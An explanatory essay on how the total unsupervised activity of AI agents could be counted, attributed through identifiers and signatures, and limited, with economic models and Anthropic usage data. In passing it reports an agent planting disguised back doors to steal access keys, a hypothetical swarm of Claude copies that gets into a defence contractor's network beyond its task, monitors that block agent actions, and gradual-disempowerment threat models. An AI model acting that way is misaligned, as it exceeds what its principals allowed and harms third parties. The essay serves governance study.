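# Registering, tracking and capping the total autonomy of AI agents

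## What total agent autonomy means and why nobody sets it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by acting through tools or services, with limited supervision. It can send an email, change a file, place an order or move money, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Companies, public bodies and private individuals now give agents work that people used to do or at least check, and each decides how much checking to keep. Total autonomy is the sum of what agents do without human review across a sector or a society. It results from these separate decisions, and nobody sets it or, at present, measures it.

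Some proposals would track the total autonomy of AI agents through identifying marks, registries and activity logs. Others would limit it through licences, charges on actions that no person reviewed, or sector quotas. All of them assume that the total matters even when each decision behind it was sensible, which is far from obvious.

### The parties and the terms

An insurer might use an agent to settle claims for cracked windscreens. The agent reads the claim, checks the policy, compares the garage's invoice with usual prices and tells a bank to pay. The insurer is the principal, the organisation the agent acts for. The developer is whoever built the model or the agent. The deployer runs the agent for itself or offers it to users, so it may be the insurer or a software firm that rents the service to the insurer. The bank is a relying party, which receives the agent's request and can refuse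 it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides the roles in much the same way, but uses the term "tool or service provider" instead of "relying party". If the agent starts another agent to check the invoice, the second one is a sub-agent.

Lawyers and economists studied delegation long before AI. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the economics of what goes wrong when one party acts for another and knows more than the other does, and from the common law of agency, under which an agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Kolt argues that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring, enforcement) might not work on software that acts at superhuman speed and scale. He also asks whether an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform may pass parts of the job to other agents. Passing work on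 in this way would make total autonomy harder to measure, because one decision by one principal could set an unknown number of agents to work. Chan and colleagues note that we lack methods for telling when an agent has created a sub-agent.

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person's involvement. Capability is what it could do if its principal let it, and in practice the two differ. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, cites an outside estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Yet the median run of Anthropic's coding agent lasts about 45 seconds, and only one run in a thousand lasts longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic concedes that the first figure measures difficulty for a human and the others measure elapsed time, but it concludes that users grant the models less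 latitude than they could handle. High autonomy also doesn't require much capability. The most autonomous tasks in the study included routine health checks on computer systems.

Autonomy is a property of a deployment rather than a model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as a configurable parameter of the software around the model, which an operator can adjust for each task, tool and company policy. An insurer, for example, can raise an agent's autonomy by changing a setting while keeping the same model, and no test of the model before release would reveal the change.

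An agent's autonomy setting can also be misleading. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent has more autonomy than the policy states when human approval is pro forma. An unsupervised action is one an agent takes that has an outside effect and that no person reviewed before it took effect. A clerk who approves four hundred actions an hour can review very little, so actions can be approved and still be unsupervised.

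### How ten firms reach a total that none of them chose

Why would a firm drop review at all? *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a small model of the decision. Let *a* be the share of an agent's actions that go through without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from one action that nobody reviewed. Errors also spread, since later actions build on earlier ones that nobody checked, and a coefficient β stands for that. The expected cost per action is then

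(1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + β*a*)

and, where *h* is smaller than *c*, it is lowest at

*a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2β*h*)

or at *a* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Where *h* exceeds *c*, the firm should review everything.

Suppose ten insurers each have agents that take a total of 10,000 routine actions a day. Checking an action costs a dollar, leaving it unchecked costs the insurer 30 cents in expected errors, and β is 1.5 (the numbers are invented). The best share to leave unchecked is then 0.78, so each insurer lets about 7,800 actions through and checks the rest. Together the ten let through about 78,000 a day, a total that no board or regulator approved.

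A total that nobody chose can still be the right one. If the insurers bear all the harm themselves, 78,000 actions a day may be exactly right, just as a city can bake the right number of loaves without anyone setting that number. The total can be too high when part of the harm falls on somebody else. Suppose each unchecked action also costs policyholders and garages 20 cents. Using 50 cents in the formula instead of 30 lowers the best share to a third, or about 33,000 actions a day across the ten firms, but no insurer has a reason of its own to use the higher figure.

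The total can also jump. With these numbers, review is no longer worth its cost once the harm to the firm falls to 25 cents per action. If all ten insurers buy from the same developer, one modest improvement to the model could end review at all of them in the same month, raising the total from 78,000 to 100,000. Better models are also likely to make review more expensive. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that keeping a reviewer vigilant costs more as the system makes fewer errors, because nearly everything the reviewer looks at is right.

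Total autonomy can go unset even when every designer is careful. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) advises designers to let routine work proceed autonomously within the application's declared limits, and to reserve review for cases where human judgment affects the safety or usefulness of the result. This is good advice for one application, but it doesn't account for how many other firms are following it.

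Some of this drift appears in Anthropic's data on its coding agent. Newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by their 750th session users did so more than 40 per cent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic reads this as a change in how users supervise the agent, not as neglect. That seems fair for code, which a programmer can test before release, but less so for payments, because interrupting the agent does not bring back money that has already left the bank.

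Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control, and they may fall so far behind that they become uncompetitive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a related case in which *N* equal firms each choose what share of their workforce to replace with AI. Every automated task saves the firm *s*, but the dismissed worker spends less, and the sector loses ℓ in sales. The firm that automated bears only ℓ/*N* of this loss. With integration costs that rise at rate *k*, each firm automates a share (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*, while the firms' joint profit would be highest at (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The gap is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, and it widens as the number of competitors grows. With one set of illustrative values and very many firms, each firm automates twice the share that would maximise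 joint profit.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model layoffs, and it is unclear whether the harm from dropping review spreads across rivals as neatly. In their model, every firm knows exactly how automation affects demand, yet they all automate too much because no firm profits from holding back, whatever the others do. If review works similarly, publishing the total would not reduce it.

### Why the sum could matter when each decision is sound

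Some harms are too spread out or appear too late for any one firm to notice. Chan and colleagues imagine a company that gives an agent the standing task of finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens applications, interviews and hires candidates, and then assesses the people it hired. A slight bias could persist for years without any single hiring decision looking wrong, and its worst effects may become visible only when someone examines the use of such agents across many companies.

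Agents that share a component, such as the same underlying model, can share its weaknesses and fail together. If one in a thousand of the 78,000 unchecked daily actions goes wrong, and the errors are independent, there are about 78 errors a day, give or take twenty, and the complaints departments can cope. If instead a flaw in a shared model spoils every action on one day in a thousand, the long-run average is the same, but 78,000 errors arrive in a single day, across all ten insurers. An insurer that tracks only its own average loss cannot tell the two situations apart beforehand. Interaction between agents can make failures worse, and Chan and colleagues cite the feedback between automated trading programs in the 2010 flash crash.

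Somebody would have to take over on such a day. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply to agents what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less able its operator is to step in when it fails. People who approve prompt after prompt stop reading them, and people who don't do a task themselves lose the skill to judge it or never acquire it. This is a position paper and some of its evidence is preliminary, but automation researchers have long known of the mechanism. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that human review can weaken in this way long before a failure exposes it. A single insurer that loses these skills can hire claims handlers from a competitor, but not if its competitors stopped training them in the same years.

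Dependence builds up in the same way. Chan and colleagues observe that a user may be unable to stop an agent without causing further failures or falling behind competitors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how operations that run at machine speed need more AI to keep pace, until nobody can remove AI from infrastructure and markets without risking collapse.

Kulveit and colleagues take this furthest. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because those systems need human labour and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has reason to educate them and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. If AI takes over enough of the work, the economy, culture and government could all become less accountable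 to people at once, with each making the others worse. Firms that no longer need workers, for instance, would use their wealth to shape the policy that was supposed to protect workers. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, even if every agent did just what its principal asked.

The argument for gradual disempowerment is long, has little measurement behind it so far, and requires AI to become a competitive substitute for people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that reasonable individual delegations could combine to weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. But it insists that dependence or temporary delegation becomes disempowerment only if people lose their influence and permanently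 lose any realistic means of regaining it. The worries about common failure and lost skill don't depend on any of these conditions, and would apply even to a group of ten insurers next year.

### The case for regulating acts instead

Many people will think this concern is overblown. Complex societies work through delegation. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) lists pilots, translators, judges, farmers and engineers among those we rely on without understanding what they do, and argues that the ethical question is how to keep delegation accountable, not whether to delegate. Nobody caps the public's total trust in accountants. If an agent defrauds a customer or leaks a medical record, whoever is responsible can face legal action, and it is hard to see what a national total of agent activity would add.

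The total also counts harmless and dangerous actions alike, so it is almost useless as a measure of danger. Anthropic had Claude score about a million of its customers' tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) for autonomy and for risk on scales of 1 to 10. Sending out meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Planting disguised back doors to steal access keys scored 8.0 and 6.0, though many of the riskiest cases were probably security tests. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, and Anthropic argues that requiring human approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise notes that oversight can undermine what makes agents worth having.

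Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Even 0.8 per cent of that sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions, from one developer's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. The objection does succeed against a single cap on everything agents do unsupervised. Such a cap would restrict reminders along with payments, and none of the arguments above supports it. The objection is weaker against tracking particular kinds of action in particular sectors. Laws against harmful acts apply only after someone has committed one. In the shared-flaw case, that would be after the 78,000 errors. In the lost-skill case, ten insurers each stopped paying for something they rarely needed, and none of them did anything culpable. Tracking would require deciding what to count and in what unit, which is a hard problem in itself.

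### Seeing the total and limiting it

Kulveit and colleagues treat measurement and restraint as separate tasks. To measure AI influence, they suggest tracking, among other things, the scale of unsupervised spending by AI systems. To restrain it, they list compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in specific domains, and progressive taxes on revenue that AI generates. They do not expect much of these restraints, which they call mostly "stopgaps". Limits give up something of value, which creates a standing incentive to evade them, and a country that imposes them alone may lose economic power to countries that do not.

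Counting has to come before restraint, at least for restraints that act on a sum. A quota on unsupervised payments can't be enforced unless someone counts the payments, and neither can a charge on each one. A licence doesn't require a count, because an authority can decide how far one insurer's agent may act alone without knowing what the other nine are doing. Counting in turn requires attribution, and how much depends on what the count is for. To estimate a total for the sector, the bank only has to know that an agent sent the instruction and not a person. To send a bill or enforce a share of a quota, the authority must know whose agent it was, even when a sub-agent three steps down the chain made the request.

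Hardly anyone is well placed to know this today. According to Chan and colleagues, the deployer can generally see all of its agent's outputs, while a relying party sees only the requests that reach its own service. A developer may see a lot of traffic but be unable to tell which requests come from the same agent. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to do this for its business customers' requests.

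## Choosing what to count

Any figure for total autonomy depends on the unit counted, and the choice of unit can reverse the ranking of two firms. Suppose firm A runs 100 agents that each take ten actions a day, and a person reviews every action before it takes effect. Firm B runs one agent that takes 5,000 actions a day, and people review 2 per cent of them. Firm A has 100 times as many agents, but firm B takes five times as many actions. If every action has an outside effect, firm B also takes 4,900 actions a day that affect the outside world without review, while firm A takes none.

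A limit on the number of agents would therefore restrict firm A, where people still check everything, but not firm B. Firm B could also change its count at will. If its software started a new copy of the agent for every 25 actions, firm B could report 200 agents a day, more than firm A, with the same 4,900 actions going unreviewed. If those copies ran one after another for seven minutes each, an inspector would find only one running at any moment.

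Firms have a reason to report a low count if agents are taxed or capped, but a high count may appeal to investors. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) notes that Salesforce, a business software company, set a goal of deploying one billion agents by the end of 2025. The table lists the main candidate units. In it, "agent" means a configured product, such as an insurer's claims agent, and a "running copy" is one instance of it at work. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

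| Unit | Who could observe it | How a firm could inflate it | How a firm could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | The deployer | Call every small automation an agent | Put many jobs under one agent's name |
| Running copies | The deployer and whoever owns the hardware | Start a new copy for each step | Give one copy many jobs in a row |
| Actions | The deployer sees all of them, each relying party only those it receives | Break a task into many small steps | Bundle many steps into one script |
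| Tokens or computing power | The developer or the cloud provider | Use a wordier or larger model | Run an open-weight model on private machines |
| Hours of unattended work | The deployer, and the developer if it runs the product | Use a slower model | Use a faster model or parallel sub-agents |
| Value transacted | Banks and payment companies | Send the same money back and forth | Settle only the net balance |
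| Actions weighted by consequence and lack of review | No single party | Overstate the stakes | Record approvals that nobody really gave |

### Why agents resist counting

Part of the difficulty is that leading developers define "agent" differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no widely accepted definition. OpenAI's definition covers systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic's requires a language model that directs its own process and tool use. A program that follows a fixed script and calls a model at one step might meet the first definition but not the second. For its study of agents in use, Anthropic adopted an even broader definition, which covers any AI system with tools that let it take actions.

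A shared definition would still leave the harder problem of deciding where one agent stops and another begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a homeowner in 2030 who lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some consult a service built on a GPT model, a cluster of cheap open-source agents probes the router and nearby access points, and the household's Alexa coordinates with the rest. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved a crucial change. This could be counted as one agent with one task, eighteen Claudes with some helpers, or several dozen agents. The developer of Kimi K2.5, an existing model, says it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task.

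Agents are harder to count than people because they can copy, split, merge and vanish. A copy may include only the model, or also the instructions and the whole conversation so far, in which case it is unclear which of the two is the original. Members of a swarm may share one task but run on models from several companies, so a count by developer would divide a single job. An owner can update the model, rewrite the instructions and add new memories until little of the original agent remains, with no obvious point at which it became a new one. Other instances last only a few minutes. Observing behaviour doesn't settle which instances to count as the same agent, because two can act alike while pursuing different goals, and researchers cannot yet reliably read those goals from a model's parameters.

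Arbel and colleagues respond by separating two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties an act to a human principal, much as banking rules tie a transaction to a known customer. Thick identity distinguishes agents from one another by sorting them into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals.

They want thick identity so that the law can act on agents directly, for instance by confiscating funds or withdrawing permissions, when no person could reasonably have prevented the harm. A penalty deters only if it falls on whatever made the decision. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty is indifferent to Anna, she has no reason to behave. If each twin is happy so long as either of them gets her way, punishing one achieves nothing, and the law has to treat the pair as a single agent. The right number of agents therefore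 depends on what the agents want, so the agent is a poor unit for an inspector to count.

The argument also depends on agents responding to penalties. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models adjust to changing legal incentives. This is some evidence that agents would respond, but a model that reacts to a fine in a simulation might not take fines into account when settling a windscreen insurance claim.

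A measure of total autonomy doesn't need thick identity. A bank that counts agents' payment instructions doesn't have to decide whether today's agent is the same one as yesterday's, and neither does an authority that bills the insurers. Even a regulator judging the risk that many agents fail together would mainly need to know which model they share. Thin identity is already hard to achieve. Arbel and colleagues point out that even well-meaning users gain if others can't trace their agents, because running an agent risks liability, and that starting a new instance is vastly easier than stealing a person's identity.

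### Counting what agents do

Actions are easier to count than agents because each one happens once, at a definite time, in a system that can record it. They can be counted even where requests can't be linked, which is why Anthropic used individual tool calls as the unit when it studied its business customers.

The weakness of counting tool calls is that one call can do far more than another. One might send an email, and another might run a script that sends ten thousand. Long chains of small steps also add a lot to the total. Anthropic acknowledges that repeated file edits give some deployments a larger share of its sample than they would have in a count of deployments. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. These problems shrink when the relying party does the counting. A bank already has a fixed definition of a payment instruction, and an insurer cannot change it by rewriting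 its own software. But adding a count of payment instructions to a count of emails doesn't give a useful total.

Developers and cloud providers can easily meter tokens and computing power, since they sell both, but neither has much to do with autonomy. An agent can use many thousands of tokens on a draft that its principal reads closely, and very few on a payment that nobody checks. More efficient models would also lower the figure even if agents kept doing the same things. Anthropic met a similar problem when it disclosed that about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research went to safety work in one week of July 2026. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company cautioned that this is an imperfect gauge of its attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time and relatively little computing.

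Hours of unattended work come closer to the ordinary meaning of autonomy. In Anthropic's timings of its coding agent, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and then fell somewhat. The fall may only reflect a change in the product's users, whose number doubled between January and mid-February. Hours also depend on the agent's speed. Anthropic sells a mode that produces output two and a half times as fast, so the same work could take well under half the time, and sub-agents working in parallel shorten it further. A cap on hours would therefore mostly encourage firms to buy faster agents.

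Anthropic also counted how often its own staff stepped in. Between August and December 2025, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions may therefore mean that the agent needed less help, but the count alone isn't enough to tell this apart from neglectful supervision.

The value agents transact is an attractive measure because banks already record it and it is somewhat related to what is at stake. Kulveit and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind, tracking unsupervised spending. But transaction value misses any harm that moves no money, such as when an insurer's agent wrongly rejects a claim or an agent deletes a customer's records. It is also hard for the developer to measure. Anthropic found agents placing cryptocurrency trades with high autonomy but could not determine whether the trades were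 executed.

### Weighting by consequence and review

The unit that best matches the worry about lost oversight is the unsupervised action, with each action weighted by how much harm it could do. If *wᵢ* is the weight of action *i*, and *rᵢ* is 1 when a person reviewed it beforehand and 0 when nobody did, the total is

*U* = Σ *wᵢ*(1 − *rᵢ*)

Firm A scores zero whatever the weights, because a person reviewed all its actions. Suppose firm B's 4,900 unreviewed actions are all meeting reminders, and a firm C lets 60 payments a day through without review. If a payment has a weight of 1 and a reminder 0.01, firm B scores 49 and firm C scores 60. If a reminder has a weight of 0.02 instead, firm B scores 98 and ranks above firm C. The ranking therefore depends on whether a reminder counts for a hundredth or a fiftieth of a payment, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle that.

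Anthropic's risk scores are the closest thing to such weights in use, but they wouldn't settle it either. Claude assigns them by general judgement, and Anthropic treats them as comparative indicators. They can support a claim that one kind of action is riskier than another, but not a sum, because an action that scores 6 isn't necessarily six times as harmful as one that scores 1.

Publishing several separate counts for each sector, such as unreviewed payments above $1,000 and unreviewed refusals of claims, would be more honest than combining them into a weighted index. A charge or quota on one kind of action needs no common scale. Separate counts would leave out any kind of action nobody thought to list, which is a real drawback, but so would a weighted index.

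Even a plain count requires someone to know whether a review took place. The bank knows that the insurer's agent made a payment and how large it was, but it is the insurer that knows whether anyone looked at it first, and the insurer would have a reason to claim that someone did. Developers can only guess from context. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. When the company checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right about the calls it classified as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates as upper bounds. The estimates can also miss human involvement, because a customer may review the result later in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

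People also appear to review less of an agent's work as tasks get harder. In the same data, they had some involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom. Whatever the reason, an average across all tasks would overstate how closely people supervise the complex ones.

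### What has been measured so far

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the field has no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy. Researchers have tried reading an agent's code, watching agents in use and rating the work agents do, and each approach measures something different.

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues inspect an agent's orchestration code, the software that surrounds a model and governs how the agent runs, and score it for impact and oversight. They tried the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on selected applications. A later version of the paper stresses that assessors don't need to run the agent on specific tasks, which avoids some of the cost and risk of live testing.

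Code inspection suits a regulator deciding whether a particular design is acceptable, and the scores could inform the autonomy levels used in some licensing proposals. But inspection alone can't produce a total, because Firm B's agent would get the same score whether it took 50 actions a day or 5,000. And if the code includes a step requesting human approval, an inspector can't tell from the code whether anyone reads the requests.

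Anthropic published figures on its own operations in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Because this counts only agents running at once on one platform, the number started over the month could be far larger. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a figure of over 30,000 for the company.

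Anthropic also analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If all of them came from those 30,000 agents, each running agent made a decision about every 80 seconds, day and night. An online monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

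Clearance by an automated monitor doesn't count as review, because no person looked. The number of unsupervised actions Anthropic's agents took could be a small or a large fraction of a billion. Engineers may have reviewed some of the work themselves, and many of the decisions probably had no effect outside the company.

Anthropic's other headline figure is that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company rated tasks from internal records, including Slack messages, on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it operates with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.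 More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

So the 26 per cent is not a share of unsupervised work. The index also measures a share rather than an amount, so if Anthropic did twice as much research at the same share, Claude would lead twice as much work but the index would not change. The figure is sensitive to the boundary between AL3 and AL4, because more than 60 per cent of the work sits at AL3 and a slightly looser reading of "close direction" could move much of it up a level. Even so, a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is too large to attribute to raters reading the scale differently, unless their practice changed considerably.

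Anthropic produced all of these numbers about itself. It plans to bring in outside evaluators, and some outside checking has begun. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had access to internal data, interviewed staff, and concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The review did not cover the number of agents or how closely people watch them. Anthropic redacted a lot of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check.

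Figures that cover more than one company tend to count something else. In a survey by Anthropic, 57 per cent of organisations said they deployed agents for multi-stage workflows, including 16 per cent that used them across several teams. By that measure, firm A and firm B are equal, since each is one organisation with agents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of companies' use of Claude involved automation, often by fully delegating a task. That figure covers many customers but only one developer, and a person may still check the result of a fully delegated task.

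*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, finds that evidence on the narrower subject of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Banks and other organisations that receive requests from every developer's agents could supply a broader count of some actions, but only if they could tell those requests from a person's.

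## Identifiers that tie an action to an agent and its owner

Websites have few reliable ways to tell whether a person or an agent sent a request, or whose agent it was. Browsers and bots send a line of text naming themselves, but any program can send any name. The network address often belongs to a cloud company that rents machines to many customers. An agent identifier would give websites something they can check.

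### One purchase, from key to revocation

Suppose an insurer's claims agent orders a $400 windscreen from a glass wholesaler's website. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how the agent could sign the order. The scheme, known as Web Bot Auth, is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

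The insurer first generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which checks them, at a web address on its own domain. That address is the identifier, and no authority has to issue or approve it. If a software firm runs the agent for the insurer, the firm would probably hold the private key, and the identifier would then name the firm.

When the agent places the order, its software attaches the signature, the web address and a line stating what the signature covers, which key made it and when it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. At a minimum, the signature covers the wholesaler's domain and the agent's address. That isn't enough for a purchase, because anyone who saw the request could reuse the signature on a different order to the same wholesaler until it expired. The agent can also sign a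 digest, a short code calculated from the contents of the order. Changing the order from one windscreen to forty would then make the signature fail. The scheme leaves the digest optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A wholesaler that takes orders from agents should require the digest and accept each signature only once.

The wholesaler then fetches the public key from the address and tests the signature. A pass shows that somebody who holds a key from that address signed those parts of the request, but not that the insurer is honest or that anyone allowed the agent to spend $400. The wholesaler has to check permission separately, perhaps against a trade account that lets this address order up to $1,000 of glass a day. If the wholesaler can't fetch the key, it can't tell whether the signature is valid, and Meunier and Major advise against treating the order as either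 genuine or forged.

Revocation is the weakest step. If a thief copies the private key, the insurer can remove the matching public key from its address, but the wholesaler may keep using a stored copy until its next refresh, which can be 24 hours in the draft's example. Until then the thief can order glass in the insurer's name, and the scheme gives the insurer no way to warn the websites. Fetching the key for every order would close this gap, but then if the insurer's server failed, none of its agents' orders could be verified. The wholesaler can block the address once it notices something odd, but other suppliers would still accept orders from it.

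### What the identifier carries and who can see it

*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, describes three choices in designing an identifier: which outputs include it, who can see it, and how specific it is to one agent.

The type of identifier depends on the form of the output. A watermark suits an image, while a request to a website can carry a line of text. A designer might also reserve identifiers for significant outputs, such as purchases or requests for more than a set amount of computing power. This avoids labelling trivial requests, but it leads to undercounting. If only orders above $500 carried an identifier, the insurer's $400 windscreens would never appear in the total, even if its agents ordered thousands of them.

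In a payment, the bank, the payee and the company that supplies the bank's software could each have a reason to see the identifier. Other agents may also need it, for instance to detect risks that arise when many agents interact. But a wholesaler, for example, sees only its own orders, so somebody must combine records from many relying parties to calculate a total for the sector. Chan and colleagues suggest that summary statistics based on identifiers could inform governments and the public about how much agents operate in high-risk settings.

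An identifier that shows only that some agent was involved is enough for a sector estimate. Billing and fraud investigations require one that identifies the particular agent, which reveals more about the user.

Chan and colleagues call the information attached to an identifier an agent card. The claims agent's card might describe the underlying model, including its test results and past incidents, and list the agent's tools and spending permission. It could also say whether a person or another agent started it, and name the developer, deployer and insurer. If a garage reported the agent for fraud, a regulator could match the identifier to the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. A longer card is more useful but reveals more and takes more work to compile, so Chan and colleagues suggest making cards more detailed when the risk is higher.

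*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a fuller scheme. It assigns an ID to each instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user and one interaction history, because two instances of the same model can behave differently after different instructions or after an attacker hijacks one of them. Each ID includes an identifier that combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. The ID also contains or links to other information, and the paper tentatively suggests starting with the developer's published description of the system, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

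Suppose the claims agent malfunctions and sends garbled orders to six suppliers. With ordinary access codes, each supplier can block the agent on its own site, but nobody connects the six complaints. If the agent shows every supplier the same ID, the deployer receives six reports about one instance and can stop it. Some information in the ID, such as the user's verified name, could be visible only to a government authority and not to suppliers.

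Several kinds of forgery could undermine this. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the supplier, which ordinary web encryption prevents, or invent one and attribute it to a trusted issuer, which digital signatures expose. He might also attach a genuine ID to his own agent. To prevent that, the deployer has to tie the ID cryptographically to the particular output. These measures don't ensure that the information in an ID is accurate. Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out that OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the published description since the first release.

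Counting IDs would be no more reliable than counting agents. Under the ID rules, asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance, while reopening a saved session keeps the old one.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a slower rate. They worry that companies could track an ID across websites, much as they track people with cookies, and use it to learn about or influence the user. Meunier and Major share part of this concern and advise that a key should stand for a company or a role, never an individual. Web Bot Auth is therefore less specific than an instance ID, so all the orders from one insurer's agents could carry the same address.

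### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Suppose the insurer lets its claims agent spend up to $1,000 a day on glass, and the claims agent starts a sub-agent to order the windscreen. If the sub-agent used the claims agent's key, the wholesaler would see a valid signature, but nobody could tell afterwards which of the two had placed the order. The sub-agent could also spend up to $1,000 a day when it needed only $400.

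It would be safer to give the sub-agent its own key and a grant, signed by the claims agent, to buy one windscreen for no more than $400. The sub-agent would show the wholesaler both this grant and the one the insurer gave the claims agent, and the wholesaler would check that the first stays within the limits of the second. If the insurer cancelled its grant, the sub-agent's would lapse too.

Even a perfect chain of grants doesn't limit total spending. If the claims agent starts five sub-agents and gives each a $400 grant, every order can pass the wholesaler's check, but together the orders can total $2,000. Someone has to keep a running balance, and no wholesaler can do that if each sub-agent orders from a different one.

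Chan, Kolt and colleagues describe how a complete chain of IDs could help police trace a crime to an agent's user. A user tells an agent to run telephone scams, and the agent starts sub-agents through several deployers. Each sub-agent gives the telephone company an ID that names its deployer and links to the original agent. The company stores the ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links to the user, with a warrant for the deployers' logs if necessary. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably find the user anyway by tracing network addresses, so the IDs may only save time.

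If one link is missing, the telephone company can still count the call as an agent's and block the sub-agent that made it. But the police may never reach the user, and the original agent can start replacements for it. For the insurers, a charge or quota would fall on nobody, or on the deployer of the last sub-agent in the chain, which may not know whom it was working for.

Links are also easy to break. A user can copy the text of one session into another by hand, or write a program that combines models from two companies, so that neither deployer sees all of the activity. A deployer could search for similar inputs across a user's sessions, but Chan, Kolt and colleagues would reserve this for high-stakes settings because it is invasive.

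Web Bot Auth doesn't supply the missing chain of delegation, which it leaves to a future document. It does allow a request to carry several signatures. In its example, Alice's agent fetches a page through a browser that another company runs. The agent signs the request, and then the browser signs both the request and the agent's signature. The website can confirm that both took part, but not that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it.

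The signer is often a platform. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* uses "signed agents" to mean agents that end users direct, where the infrastructure or browsing platform signs the requests. The wholesaler may learn from this signature which platform the order came through, but not which of the platform's customers wanted the glass. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, reports that Cloudflare is experimenting with an extra line in the request that gives the operator's name and how it will use the content. That would help, but somebody would still have to vouch for this information.

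### Standards, drafts and company directories

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and many proposals that look like standards are only drafts of this kind. Meunier and Major's earlier *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026) carries a notice that the IETF does not endorse it and that it has no formal standing. An IETF working group adopted their current version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's history of the document. The group intends it to become a standard, but it can still change or fail.

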